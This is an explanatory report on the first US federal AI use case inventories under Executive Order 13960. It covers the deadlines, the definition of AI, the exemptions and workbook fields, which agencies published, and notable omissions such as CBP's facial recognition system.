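# The First US Federal AI Use Case Inventories, 2021–2022

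## What were agencies told to list, and by when?

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 13960, "Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Government", on 3 December 2020, in the last weeks of his first term. It required most civilian federal agencies to list the ways they used or planned to use artificial intelligence (AI), share the list with other agencies, and publish as much of it as they lawfully could. The list is called an AI use case inventory, and each entry, or use case, describes one purpose for which the agency uses or plans to use AI. Instructions for the first round went out in October 2021, and the first public inventories appeared in June 2022.

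The order (Federal Register, 2020) treats public trust as a condition for wider use of AI in government. It sets nine principles. Agencies' AI must, for example, be lawful, accurate, secure, understandable to the people who work with it, and regularly monitored, and agencies must be open about how they use it. The inventories were partly a way to apply these principles. While compiling its list, an agency had to check the AI it already ran against the order. Within 120 days of finishing the list, it had to draw up a plan to fix or retire any application that didn't comply.

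The order binds agencies, but outsiders cannot sue to enforce it, even if an agency's list is missing. In *The government is struggling to track its AI. And that's a problem*, a 2023 investigation by the government technology news outlet FedScoop, Christie Lawrence of Stanford's RegLab stressed that the order has the force of law, unlike the White House's later Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.

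### Who had to make a list

The order exempts the Defense Department and any agency, or part of one, that works wholly within the intelligence community. A department with an intelligence office therefore still had to list its other offices' AI uses. The order also exempts independent regulatory agencies, as defined by federal statute. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission submitted no inventory for this reason, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress.

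The order applies to the remaining agencies if they "have use cases for AI" within its scope. Read literally, this means an agency with no AI had nothing to file, and the order does not require it to say that it has none. An outsider who finds no list on an agency's website cannot tell from that alone whether the agency had nothing to report or had not compiled its list. A separate law, the AI in Government Act of 2020, provides for a written statement that an agency neither uses AI nor expects to. But that duty begins only when the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' management and spending, issues a particular memorandum. OMB had only drafted that memorandum when GAO reported in December 2023.

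### The timetable

The order sets deadlines as intervals rather than calendar dates, and most of the intervals start only when an earlier step is finished. The CIO Council, the OMB-led council of federal agencies' chief information officers, had 60 days from the signing to settle the criteria and format for the inventories. Agencies then had 180 days from the completion of that guidance to prepare their inventories, and had to prepare them again every year. Each agency had to share its inventory with other agencies within 60 days of completing it and make it public within 120 days of completing it.

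If the Council had issued its guidance on time, by 1 February 2021, the inventories would have been due by 31 July and the public versions by 28 November. *Agencies Begin to Comply with 2020 Executive Order on AI Transparency* (Winters, 2022) gives the last two deadlines as August and December 2021, which is the same calculation in round months. Ben Winters, then a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, complained that most of the government's actions under the order had come "well past the established deadlines".

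The guidance is dated 6 October 2021, about eight months after it was due. (A Stanford white paper of late 2022 misdates it.) The 180-day period ran from that date to 4 April 2022, so an agency with no inventory in August 2021 had not yet broken the 180-day rule. EPIC's dates are a fair measure of how far the whole programme had slipped, but a poor measure of any one agency's conduct. *Community of Practice and Shared Solution Actions*, part of the government's 2021 action plan on data, refers readers to the Council's guidance instead of giving a target date for the inventories.

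The Council then set a firm deadline of 22 March 2022 for agencies to upload their inventories to MAX, the government's internal information-sharing website, FedScoop reported. This deadline was 13 days before the order's limit and covered both completing the inventory and sharing it. Each agency had to publish its inventory within 120 days of completing it, so an agency that finished on 22 March had until 20 July 2022.

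| Step | Limit in the order | Date if the guidance had been on time | First round in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIO Council issues guidance | 60 days from signing | 1 February 2021 | 6 October 2021 |
| Agency completes its inventory | 180 days from guidance | 31 July 2021 | 22 March 2022 (the Council's deadline) |
| Agency shares it within government | 60 days from completion | 29 September 2021 | 22 March 2022 (the same upload) |
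| Agency publishes it | 120 days from completion | 28 November 2021 | 20 July 2022 at the latest; first lists in June |

FedScoop's account and Digital Government Hub's *2024 Federal Agency Inventories of AI Use Cases* both give the June date, so the earliest lists met the deadline, but many agencies missed it.

An agency's "2021 inventory" and its "fiscal year 2022 inventory" belong to the same round. The Council called its instructions the "2021 Guidance", so GAO sometimes refers to agencies' "2021" inventories. Elsewhere in the same audit, GAO assigns those submissions to fiscal year 2022. Both labels are defensible, since the guidance was issued in October 2021, when fiscal year 2022 began, and the inventories were due in March 2022. NASA labeled its own list, dated October 2022, "fiscal year 2022".

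### What counted as AI

For a definition, the order points to section 238(g) of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019. This 2019 statutory definition has five parts. In plain words, AI is any of the following:

- a system that copes with varied and unpredictable circumstances without much human oversight, or that learns from experience and does better as it takes in data;
- a system, in software, hardware or some other form, that does work calling for human-like abilities such as perceiving, planning or communicating;
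- a system built to think or act like a human, a class that includes neural networks;
- a system built to act rationally, such as a software agent or a robot that perceives, reasons and decides in pursuit of a goal;
- a set of techniques, machine learning among them, meant to approximate a cognitive task.

Meeting one part was enough: the Council's own worked examples rest on the assumption that each system meets "one or more" of the criteria.

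This definition is very wide, and its boundaries are unclear. Under the first part alone, a program can qualify either by running unsupervised in unpredictable conditions or by learning. Older software that follows rules written by experts is harder to classify. GAO's audit describes such systems as the "first wave" of AI and gives tax-preparation programs as an example. Whether those programs meet the 2019 definition depends on whether filling in a tax return requires human-like cognition, and the statute has no test for that.

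The order adopts the definition only "as a reference point" and leaves OMB to supply further definitions in later guidance. OMB was supposed to publish a roadmap for that guidance within 180 days of the signing, by 1 June 2021. More than two years later, GAO's draft report still recommended that it do so. GAO treated the matter as settled only when a new executive order, in October 2023, set out OMB's tasks and deadlines. In the first round, agencies therefore had the statute's five-part definition, the Council's guidance and their own judgment. Some also had definitions of their own. The Environmental Protection Agency's, for instance, describes AI as a branch of computer science, which gives agency staff little help in deciding whether to list a given program. Agencies applied the 2019 definition unevenly.

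### What agencies could leave out

Agencies did not have to list every system that met the definition. The order covers AI that serves an agency's mission, improves its decisions or gives the public a specified benefit. It applies to new and existing AI, whether standalone or part of a larger system, and whether developed by agency staff or a contractor. Agencies had to list only uses that were neither classified nor sensitive, and the order does not define "sensitive". The order also excludes three categories of AI.

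- **National security.** AI used in defense or national security systems is out, even if the system serves that purpose only in part. An agency may itself determine that a system is a national security system.
- **Common commercial products.** AI embedded in everyday products is out. The order's examples are word processors and map navigation.
- **Research and development.** AI research and development is out, although the order's principles "should inform" research aimed at future government uses.

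The Council supplemented the guidance with three example scenarios, which Winters reproduced. In one, a clinician in the Department of Veterans Affairs medical system consults an AI-powered dashboard that shows a patient's risk score and the factors contributing most to it before deciding on treatment. The department should list the dashboard because it influences decisions, even though the clinician makes the final decision.

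In another scenario, an agency buys Microsoft Office, which the seller advertises as using AI to suggest better wording. The agency does not have to list it, because the AI is part of a common commercial product. But if the software let the agency train the algorithm for its own purposes, the exemption would no longer apply.

In the remaining scenario, a use counts as "planned" before the agency has bought anything. The agency has asked for bids on a tool to analyze a large volume of images, and its market research makes it highly confident that the purchase will produce a system with human-like visual processing. It should list the tool now.

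This last example is hard to reconcile with the research exclusion. A tool that an agency intends to buy belongs in the inventory before any contract exists, but if the agency's own engineers were developing the same tool, it could count as research and development and be left out. FedScoop found the line between planned uses and research unclear, and cited the Environmental Protection Agency, whose spokesperson said several AI projects were missing from its inventory because they were "still in development". By the reasoning in the image-analysis example, some projects at that stage would be planned uses. The order's text doesn't settle whether such projects are planned uses or excluded research.

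### The workbook

The Council also gave agencies a workbook with nine numbered groups of fields to fill in. Five of the groups were required, according to GAO's breakdown of the format.

| Group | What the agency had to enter |
|---|---|
| 1. Identification | Name of the use case; the agency or sub-agency; the office responsible |
| 2. Contact | Name and email address of a person who could take inquiries, plus an additional contact |
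| 3. Summary | What the AI does, in at most 200 words, with a high-level description of its inputs and outputs |
| 4. Life cycle stage | One of four stages, with room for comments |
| 5–8. | Optional |
| 9. Releasability | Whether to withhold the entry from the public inventory and, if so, why |

(A sub-agency is a body within a larger parent agency, as the Federal Aviation Administration is within the Department of Transportation.)

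These compulsory fields show that a use exists and whom to ask about it. None covers how many people the system affects, what harm it might do, or whether the agency has checked it against the order's nine principles. The order's text does not require "Algorithmic Impact Assessments", structured reviews of what an automated system may do to people, although Winters wrote that it does. The 2021 action plan on data separately committed the CIO Council to producing an assessment tool by the end of that year.

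The choices for life cycle stage were planned, in production for less than six months, in production for less than a year, and in production for more than a year. The second and third overlap, since a system in production for three months fits both, and there was no "other" option. Officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that none of the choices accurately described their systems, and the department entered "FDA approved" for one system, referring to clearance by the Food and Drug Administration.

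The ninth group covered whether an entry could be made public. If an agency answered "yes" to withholding, it had to give a reason, and both the entry and the reason appeared only in the internal government inventory. If it answered "no," it marked the entry as releasable to the public, but it still had to post the entry on its own website.

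## Which agencies published a list, and which did not?

Each agency posted its list on its own website, so checking which agencies had complied meant looking them up one by one. Three Stanford researchers did this in the autumn of 2022. In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, a conference paper from August 2023, Lawrence, Cui and Ho found no public list for between 47 and 78 percent of agencies, depending on which agencies they counted and how. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI had published an earlier version, *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy*, as a white paper on 20 December 2022.

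### How the researchers searched

The order covers "agencies" but doesn't name them, so the researchers compiled their own list. They started with 278 agencies in a sourcebook from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies how agencies work. They removed the exempt ones, including 19 independent regulators, and a few bodies that had closed, changed their names or never started work. The final list had 220 agencies, including the Executive Office of the President, which the researchers added although they doubted that it counts as an agency.

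They looked for each agency's list at the web address the CIO Council had recommended, through a Google search for the agency's name with the words "artificial intelligence use case inventory", through the agency's own search box, and on AI.gov, where the White House's National AI Initiative Office kept a page of links to agencies' lists. They began in late October 2022, about three months after the lists were due to be public, and kept the results current to at least 11 November, with spot checks into early December.

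This method finds only public lists. An agency counts as missing if it uploaded its inventory only to MAX, or if none of the four searches found its list. Lawrence and colleagues accept that they may have overlooked some lists, but argue that lists should be easy to find.

### Six results for one question

The table shows how many agencies had no public list.

| Agencies considered | Sub-agencies counted separately | Sub-agencies counted with their parent |
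|---|---|---|
| All in scope | 168 of 220 (76%) | 61 of 78 (78%) |
| Large (more than 400 employees) | 78 of 125 (62%) | 21 of 37 (57%) |
| Large, with a known AI use | 23 of 49 (47%) | 11 of 23 (48%) |

The 76 percent figure is a poor guide to how many agencies broke the order. It is a share of all 220 agencies, including many small ones that may never have used AI, and the order may have required nothing of them. The bottom row is a better guide because every agency in it appeared to have something to list.

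Sub-agencies are also hard to count separately, because neither the order nor the Council's guidance explained whether a sub-agency should publish its own list or contribute to its parent's. Parent agencies published all but one of the lists; the other came from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. The researchers therefore credited a sub-agency if its parent's list included at least one of the sub-agency's uses.

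The Justice Department and its 14 sub-agencies, for example, count as 15 units. Justice published a list with entries from the Drug Enforcement Administration and the Federal Bureau of Investigation, so the department and those two agencies count as having published. The other 12 units, 80 percent of the department's total, are among the 168 counted as having no list, even though the department published one.

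Some of those 12 may have had no AI to report, and others may never have answered the department's request. Lawrence and colleagues suspect that offices elsewhere did not answer. In the Energy Department's list, each of the three contributing offices named one contact for all its entries, which suggests that other offices may not have given anyone the job. At Interior, the Geological Survey supplied 55 of the department's 65 entries. Some appear to describe joint work with the Fish and Wildlife Service, which listed nothing itself and so counts as missing.

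Counting by parent agency avoids these problems but favors large departments, because one entry from one office is enough for the whole department to count as having published a list.

### Agencies already known to use AI

To identify agencies with AI uses to list, the researchers relied on *Government by Algorithm*, a February 2020 report to ACUS that Ho had co-written. The report drew on a web search of 142 large agencies, conducted between January and August 2019, and identified 157 AI uses at 64 of them. It counted a use if the agency had deployed machine learning for a core function or had considered doing so, but excluded pure research. Of the 64 agencies, 49 fell within the order's scope, or 23 when grouped by parent agency.

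The survey could undercount or overcount the agencies using AI in 2022. It covered only machine learning, a narrower field than the 2019 statutory definition, and agencies had probably adopted more AI by 2022. But some of the projects from 2019 may have ended by then. Lawrence and colleagues therefore rechecked the 23 parent agencies and looked for other, current uses where the original evidence was unclear. They remained unsure about the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, where the evidence was indirect, and the International Trade Commission, whose project may have been research. Excluding these two, neither of which had a list, nine of the remaining 21 agencies (43 percent) had none.

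The paper's text states that "only 11" of the 23 parent agencies had published an inventory, but its table lists 12 that had and 11 that had not. The correct number is 12, because the published rate of 48 percent missing matches 11 of 23 agencies.

One of the 11 is the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), which had posted a statement that it had no relevant uses. The researchers counted that statement as a published inventory in their totals for all agencies and for large agencies, but not for this group, because the 2020 survey had found AI at HUD. If they had counted it here too, 13 of the 23 agencies would count as having published an inventory.

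### Who was missing

Besides HUD, the missing agencies with known AI uses were:

- the Departments of Education and the Treasury;
- the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles federal buildings and purchasing;
- the Small Business Administration, the National Archives and the Postal Service;
- the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the International Trade Commission;
- the Railroad Retirement Board and the Legal Services Corporation.

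Treasury published no list, so its tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service, disclosed nothing either, although it uses machine learning to detect refund fraud. GSA's absence is odd because it houses the AI Center of Excellence, which Congress set up to help other agencies adopt AI.

The sharpest divide is between the CFO Act agencies and the rest. The CFO Act agencies are the 24 large agencies named in the Chief Financial Officers Act of 1990. The order covers 22 of them, all except the Defense Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. By November 2022, 17 of the 22 (77 percent) had published a list or a statement that they had no AI uses.

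| Public inventory in November 2022 | CFO Act agencies covered by the order |
|---|---|
| List of uses | Agriculture, Commerce, Energy, Health and Human Services, Homeland Security, Interior, Justice, Labor, State, Transportation, Veterans Affairs, Environmental Protection Agency, NASA, Social Security Administration, US Agency for International Development (USAID) |
| Statement of no uses | HUD, National Science Foundation (NSF) |
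| Nothing found | Education, Treasury, GSA, Office of Personnel Management, Small Business Administration |

Across all 78 parent agencies, the researchers found lists from only the same 17, so they found none from the 56 parent agencies outside the CFO Act. OMB, which is part of the Executive Office of the President, had apparently not published a list either. It sits on the CIO Council, and the 71 percent publication rate for council members is possible only if neither OMB nor the National Archives had posted one.

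### Agencies that declared no uses

HUD, NSF and NIST each stated that it had no AI uses meeting the order's requirements. They may still have used AI, since the order leaves out research, common commercial products and sensitive uses.

NIST reported no AI uses. The Responsible AI Institute, a nonprofit that certifies AI systems, found it hard to believe that NIST used none, and suggested in its review, *Federal Government AI Use Cases*, that all its uses might be classified or sensitive. The research exclusion seems a likelier explanation, since NIST is a scientific institute.

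HUD's answer is harder to accept. The 2020 survey had identified a prototype chatbot at HUD, and FedScoop found a December 2020 report in which HUD said its Federal Housing Administration would add an AI chatbot. Lawrence and colleagues also cite 2021 press coverage of an AI platform that HUD had introduced to fight fraud in grant spending. HUD did not answer FedScoop's questions, so it is unclear whether the department had dropped these projects, considered them exempt or overlooked them.

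The Responsible AI Institute also lists USAID among the agencies that reported no relevant uses. Lawrence and colleagues do not count its inventory as empty, and their total of 17 CFO Act agencies depends on counting USAID as having published. In the summer of 2023, FedScoop described a USAID inventory that gave each use's start date and whether it was contracted work. USAID may have changed its page between the reviews. The disagreement affects the number of agencies that declared no uses, but not the publication rate, because a statement of no uses also counted as publishing.

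### Why so many had no list

Lawrence and colleagues mainly blame agencies' lack of technical staff and of senior officials committed to the work. They cite an estimate that less than 2 percent of new machine learning PhDs went into government in 2020, compared with 60 percent into industry. But an agency can compile a basic list without that expertise. Education, GSA and the Environmental Protection Agency told FedScoop that they had compiled theirs through "data calls", asking their offices what AI they used. A data call requires someone with the authority to make offices reply, so the lack of committed leadership is the more convincing part of the explanation.

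Unclear instructions also contributed to the gaps. Agencies had to decide for themselves whether the order covered them, whether their sub-agencies should publish separately, which systems counted as AI, and whether to post an empty list. A small agency with little or no AI could reasonably read the order as requiring nothing. That excuse is weaker for Treasury and Education, which the order plainly covered and which had known AI uses.

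The researchers also suggest that agencies may have given less weight to the order because it came from a departing president and they expected it not to last. This could help explain the slow start, though the Biden administration kept the order and issued the instructions for it. The order's timing cannot explain why the CFO Act agencies did so much better than the others, since every agency faced the same order.

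OMB's stronger influence over the CFO Act agencies fits that pattern better. But these agencies are also bigger and better staffed, so the comparison does not separate OMB's influence from capacity. Size alone does not explain which agencies published. At least 15 parent agencies outside the CFO Act had more than 400 employees, and none had published an inventory, including the Postal Service, one of the country's largest employers.

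An OMB statement from August 2023 supports this explanation. FedScoop's *OMB acknowledges issues with process for inventorying AI use cases* quotes a spokesperson as saying that 2023 was "the first year small agencies have been required to join this process". Neither the order nor the Council's 2021 guidance exempted small agencies. But if OMB did not press them to take part in the first round, many of the 56 parent agencies outside the CFO Act may not have known they were expected to publish. Those 56 make up most of the 61 that had no list.

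The same gap appeared when the White House pushed harder on a related requirement. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025) examined whether agencies had published either plans for complying with OMB's 2024 rules on AI or a written statement that they did not use AI. Within weeks of the deadline, all 24 CFO Act agencies had done so, but only six of 11 other large agencies had. The overall rate was 86 percent, far higher than for earlier AI mandates, and the researchers again stressed the need for senior leadership. The comparison is indirect because these were compliance plans, not inventories.

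### Lists that were late or not yet public

Some agencies had compiled inventories but not yet published them. The file name of the spreadsheet that Interior eventually posted marks it as a submission to MAX on 18 March 2022, four days before the Council's deadline. In August 2023 the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal utility, told FedScoop that it had compiled an inventory but was still reviewing it for security. The National Archives did not say it would post its inventory until FedScoop asked about the requirement. GAO, which examined agencies' inventories and supporting data, later found that 20 agencies had reported uses.

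Other agencies were late. Education finished its first inventory in February 2023, 11 months after the deadline. By April the inventory had one entry, a student-aid chatbot called Aidan. The Office of Personnel Management appears to have had no inventory until 2023. The Small Business Administration's inventory, dated May 2023, listed no uses, although the agency had announced that month that it used AI to vet loan applications. A spokesperson told FedScoop that the first phase had covered only AI for internal efficiency.

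Lawrence and colleagues name these three agencies, along with Treasury and GSA, among those that posted an inventory or an explanation after the white paper appeared. These were the five CFO Act agencies that had been missing in November, so by August 2023 all 22 CFO Act agencies covered by the order had published something, though some of it belonged to the second annual round. The researchers do not claim that their study caused the late postings. They take them as further evidence of OMB's influence, since all but one of the late agencies they knew of were CFO Act agencies.

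Some agencies outside that group had barely begun. The Selective Service System, which registers people for a possible military draft, was still working on its first inventory in August 2023.

### How a reader found the lists

The Council had only "encouraged" agencies to use a standard web address. HUD, Homeland Security and NSF did so. Justice put its list among its open-government files, and Social Security used its general data page. Interior posted a spreadsheet, while Commerce and Energy posted PDFs. A reader who wanted to compare agencies had to copy the entries into a single table.

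AI.gov's page of links made the search easier but was incomplete. The Stanford researchers had found NASA's list by November 2022, but according to FedScoop, AI.gov appears to have added NASA only on 16 August 2023, together with the Office of Personnel Management. John Davisson, a lawyer at EPIC, complained that the public "shouldn't have to go hunting on dozens of agency websites". MeriTalk, a government technology news site, counted 27 departments and agencies with inventories. Its examples include GSA, so the count postdates the Stanford search.

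AI.gov then replaced the links with one combined file. FedScoop's *U.S. government discloses more than 700 AI use cases* describes it as a compilation of agencies' individual postings. Digital Government Hub's *Government Uses of AI Repository* (2023) dates the file's last update to 1 September 2023. AI.gov was still adding links on 16 August, so the switch probably came later that month. By then some agencies, including GSA and Social Security, had already updated their inventories for 2023, so the combined file is not a reliable record of the first round.

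### From executive order to statute

Congress had meanwhile passed the Advancing American AI Act in December 2022, as part of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2023. The act requires agencies to keep inventories of their AI uses. Because this requirement is in a statute, a president cannot revoke it without Congress, as he could an executive order.

The Act also covers independent regulators, which the order had exempted, because it uses the general federal definition of an agency. One such regulator is the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which oversees the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. FHFA had already filed its uses on MAX when FedScoop contacted it in August 2023, and it published them on 24 August. FHFA's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2023) cites both the Act and the order.

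An OMB spokesperson told FedScoop in August 2023 that an agency that does not use AI must post a statement saying so. OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) put the rule in writing, requiring such an agency to notify OMB and post a notice on its website.

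## What did agencies count as AI, and what did they leave out?

Agencies that published inventories in 2022 used the same definition and exclusions but produced very different lists. Some listed research projects, although the order excluded research. Others left out working systems they had described publicly elsewhere, including facial recognition at the border.

### Where the entries came from

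At Commerce, Interior and Energy, a single office supplied about three-quarters or more of the entries that the department posted.

| Department | Entries posted in 2022 | Largest contributor | Other contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce | 49 | National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA): 36 (73%) | Four sub-agencies: 13 |
| Interior | 65 | Geological Survey: 55 (85%) | Rest of the department: 10 |
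| Energy | 45 | Idaho National Laboratory: 34 (76%) | Office of Electricity: 10; Brookhaven National Laboratory: 1 |

These shares depend on who reported as well as on who used AI. For example, the Department of Commerce's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use Case Inventory* (2022), dated 19 September, has no entry from the Census Bureau. The Bureau may have had nothing to report or may never have answered the department, and the posted list doesn't show which.

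The best evidence that some offices did not answer comes from the Department of Energy. In 2020 its Office of Fossil Energy, as it was then called, advertised "over 60 AI-enabled projects underway". The office contributed nothing to the department's 2022 list, and Lawrence and colleagues find it implausible that the list's 45 entries cover all of Energy's AI. Some of the office's projects may have ended by then, and others may have been exempt as research. But if Energy left them out for that reason, it applied the exemption more strictly than NOAA did.

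NOAA may also have listed so many uses because, as Lawrence and colleagues suggest, a long list helped it show the public why its AI work needed more money, which it later received. That motive is a guess, and a simpler explanation is that NOAA's forecasters and marine biologists use a lot of machine learning.

### How agencies gathered their entries

FedScoop's August 2023 review, which mixes lists from 2022 and 2023, found that agencies searched for AI in different ways. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the Education Department and GSA used data calls, which depended on offices recognizing their own software as AI. The Labor Department began with its AI Center of Excellence, which managed most of the department's AI uses, and then asked other units to report theirs.

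The Office of the Chief Artificial Intelligence Officer at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) compiled the department's list for fiscal year 2022, *Artificial Intelligence Use Cases*. A central office can apply one reading of the definition of AI throughout, but it still needs other offices to report the tools they bought or built themselves.

The Small Business Administration listed no AI uses in its May 2023 inventory. To compile it, the agency checked the systems it tracks under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act. Security records describe whole systems, so a search of them can easily miss an AI feature inside a larger product.

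### Research projects and entries without obvious AI

Several entries in the Department of Commerce's 2022 list look like research. One NOAA entry is only a citation of a 2021 paper on improving temperature and rainfall forecasts with neural networks. In another, staff "investigated replacing" a wave model for the Great Lakes with two machine learning models. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration listed a project investigating whether a neural network can classify obstacles that weaken radio signals.

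The exclusion for research is hard to apply at a scientific agency, where staff often study and use the same tool. ProbSevere, a NOAA model that predicts hail, tornadoes and severe wind, went into operation in October 2020, but its entry in the 2022 inventory describes developing the next version. A strict reader could exclude that work as research, but it could also count as an improvement to an existing use. GAO found that agencies had entered "research and design" and "exploratory" as life cycle stages, though the Council had offered neither as a choice. Those agencies evidently thought that early research belonged in the inventory.

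Other Commerce entries identify no AI. The description of Coral Reef Watch, which warns of conditions that can bleach coral, mentions satellite data and modeling but no AI technique. The entry for a fisheries image library describes a central store of monitoring data, which could help train AI but would not meet the 2019 definition by itself.

A later, undated version of the Department of the Interior's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use Case Inventory* includes a Geological Survey entry for a hydraulic model of Joachim Creek, used to map floods. The letters "AI" appear in the entry only as the label of a cross-section of the creek. Someone may have searched project descriptions for "AI" and added the matches without reading them, but the inventory gives no explanation for the entry.

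The same Interior list includes a project that uses multiple linear regression, a standard statistical method, to calculate limits on aluminum in fresh water. The *Treasury AI Use Case Inventory* (May 2023) included a pilot at the Bureau of Engraving and Printing that used logistic regression, a related method, to predict late deliveries. The 2019 definition covers systems that learn from data and improve, which could include both projects, but an agency that reserved "AI" for more complex models would have left them out.

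### Known systems that were missing

The best-documented omission is the Traveler Verification Service, a facial recognition system that Customs and Border Protection (CBP), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), uses to match facial images of people entering and leaving the country. Lawrence and colleagues found that DHS's 2022 list included other CBP uses but not this one. Commerce's 2022 list did include a NOAA project that uses facial recognition software to tell individual sea turtles apart.

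DHS's inventory also had gaps outside CBP. In August 2023 FedScoop found that the only entry for the Transportation Security Administration, the airport security agency, was Airport Hotspot Throughput, an algorithm for assessing COVID-19 risk. The agency's facial recognition program was missing. DHS did not respond to FedScoop's questions. FedScoop also reported that later that year the department added a tool that tags unlabeled pages in immigration applications, which it appears to have disclosed elsewhere before.

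A 2017 audit credited the Internal Revenue Service's (IRS) Return Review Program with increasing fraud detection, but the program was missing in 2022 because Treasury, the IRS's parent agency, had posted no inventory. The Social Security Administration did post one, but it had only five entries, a total that Lawrence and colleagues call questionable. The agency had published a privacy assessment of its Anti-Fraud Enterprise Solution in 2018. That system belonged in the inventory if it used AI, as the order defined it, and was still running in 2022.

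The evidence against HUD is weaker because the chatbot found there in the 2020 survey was only a prototype. But the Department of Commerce listed two chatbots in September 2022, one of them explicitly a pilot. HUD could have listed a chatbot at the same stage within the rules.

### Could a rule explain the missing border system?

The Traveler Verification Service is a useful test of the exclusions because CBP had published so much about it. Matching faces requires human-like perception, so the service meets at least one part of the 2019 definition. It supports CBP's mission of checking who enters and leaves the country. CBP was already using it, so the uncertainty over planned uses does not apply.

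The research exclusion does not apply to a system in daily operation, even if CBP was still improving it. The exclusion for common commercial products does not apply either, because a matching service for border checks is very different from a product such as a word processor. The order would still apply if a vendor supplied the underlying algorithm, because it covers AI that agencies buy as well as AI they build.

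"Sensitive" is a more plausible ground for the omission, because the order does not define the word. CBP acknowledged that facial recognition raises particular privacy issues. But it had also published six privacy impact assessments and a website about the program, and described its approach as "aggressively transparent", so a summary of at most 200 words need not have revealed anything new.

National security is the strongest argument for leaving the service out, because DHS could have decided for itself that border screening qualified, at least in part. But in November 2023 DHS added facial comparison uses to its inventory, according to EPIC's *Homeland Security adds facial comparison, machine learning uses to AI inventory* (2023). Winters called the late and incomplete disclosure "concerning" and hoped that OMB's upcoming guidance would not broadly exempt such "national security" tools.

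DHS may also have included the service in the version it uploaded to MAX but withheld it from the public one, in which case only people inside government would have seen its reason. Based on the public record, only a discretionary judgment about sensitivity or national security could justify the omission, and it may equally have been an oversight.

Later lists give facial recognition far more prominence. DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory* (2025), the web page for its 2024 list, describes a field for whether a use involves face recognition or face capture. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) reports that the 2025 inventory shows extensive use of the technology at CBP and Immigration and Customs Enforcement. DHS therefore came to treat facial recognition at CBP as reportable, though these sources do not establish that the Traveler Verification Service has its own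 entry.

### Planned uses and commercial products

Agencies also differed on how far a project had to advance before it counted as planned. The projects that EPA left out as still in development had appeared in a July 2022 presentation for its homeland security office. In September 2022, the Department of Commerce took a broader view, listing a tool that "will allow" trade officials to spot possible dumping, the sale of imports at unfairly low prices. It also listed a trademark search system and the inputs it was "anticipated" to use.

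That trademark system is an off-the-shelf product from Clarivate, so Commerce evidently did not think the exclusion for common commercial products covered everything on sale. The order's own examples support this reading, since many people use word processors and map navigation but few need to compare trademark images. A later Department of Justice list, which contains dates from 2023, also included commercial products such as ShotSpotter, which locates suspected gunfire from sound, and Amazon Rekognition, which analyzes images and video.

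It is harder to say whether general-purpose chatbots belonged in the inventories. In 2023 the Transportation Department deleted an entry about air traffic staff using ChatGPT to help write code, after FedScoop asked about it. The department said it had included the entry in "error". The deletion was consistent with the order's exclusion of common commercial products if ChatGPT counts as one. But Lawrence and colleagues question whether the exclusion makes sense for such tools, since an agency may rely on a common product for important work. For example, an official could use ChatGPT to assess an application as well as to tidy an email.

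### How much an entry told the reader

The public lists had no common format. Commerce's 2022 list has five columns: use, bureau, contact name, contact email and description. It has no column for life cycle stage, although the Council's workbook required one, so readers must infer from the description whether a system is running. FedScoop found in August 2023 that the State Department and the Social Security Administration gave only a name, a summary and the responsible office. The later Department of Justice list has 19 fields, including the AI technique, the source of the training data and whether the agency can audit performance.

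More fields did not always mean more useful information, as three entries show:

| Entry | What it describes | Performance information |
|---|---|---|
| NOAA, BANTER (2022) | A classifier for sounds, with the name of its machine learning method | None |
| NOAA, ice seal detection (2022) | Software that finds seals in aerial images and identifies their species | Goals: false positive rate below 50%, accuracy above 90% |
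| FBI, tip scoring (later list, with 2023 dates) | Software that estimates how likely a tip is to be a useful lead | None |

The one-line BANTER entry leaves out which sounds the software classifies and who uses the results. The seal entry is more informative, but its figures are NOAA's targets rather than measurements of how well the software worked.

The FBI entry is much longer, and the system it describes has far greater consequences for people. The software scores calls and electronic tips and screens social media posts directed to the FBI. Only posts that score above a threshold go forward for review, so a low score can keep a real threat from reaching a reviewer. According to the entry, the training data came from earlier reviewers' work, and the FBI can test the code and monitor its performance. The entry does not give the threshold or the share of serious tips the software misses.

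Lawrence and colleagues found that many agencies volunteered performance benchmarks or evaluation measures in 2022, although the order did not require them. DHS also linked many entries to privacy assessments, EPA and HHS linked some to publications, and Labor, Interior and Justice referred to public code. Readers can use these sources to check part of an agency's account.

### What later instructions changed

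The 2023 instructions kept the main exclusions. According to GovCDOIQ's summary, *Guidance for Creating Agency Inventories of AI Use Cases per EO 13960*, agencies could still leave out several categories, including sensitive uses, national security systems, common commercial products and research. OMB made the larger changes in its August 2024 instructions and its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025).

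| Issue | First round | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned uses | An example but no general test | Planned once the agency has allocated funds or resources, or approved a formal plan | "Pre-deployment" covers uses in development or acquisition |
| Research | Exempt | Exempt unless the AI strongly influences decisions about individuals or has approval to move into operations | Same exceptions, plus research meant to develop a particular AI application for agency use |
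| Common commercial products | Exempt | No exemption | Agencies may report 20 everyday uses collectively, unless a use is high-impact |
| Simple systems | No specific rule | Simplicity does not exclude a system, but software that follows only human-written rules is not AI | Agencies consult technical notes in an OMB memorandum |

The 2024 instructions would settle several of the disputes from the early lists. They would not exclude Treasury's logistic regression pilot for being too simple, and EPA could no longer omit a tool for its own use merely because it was in development. Agencies can now report everyday uses collectively, including generating code with AI, as the air traffic staff did, and unlocking a phone with facial recognition. They cannot report matching travelers' faces at the border this way.

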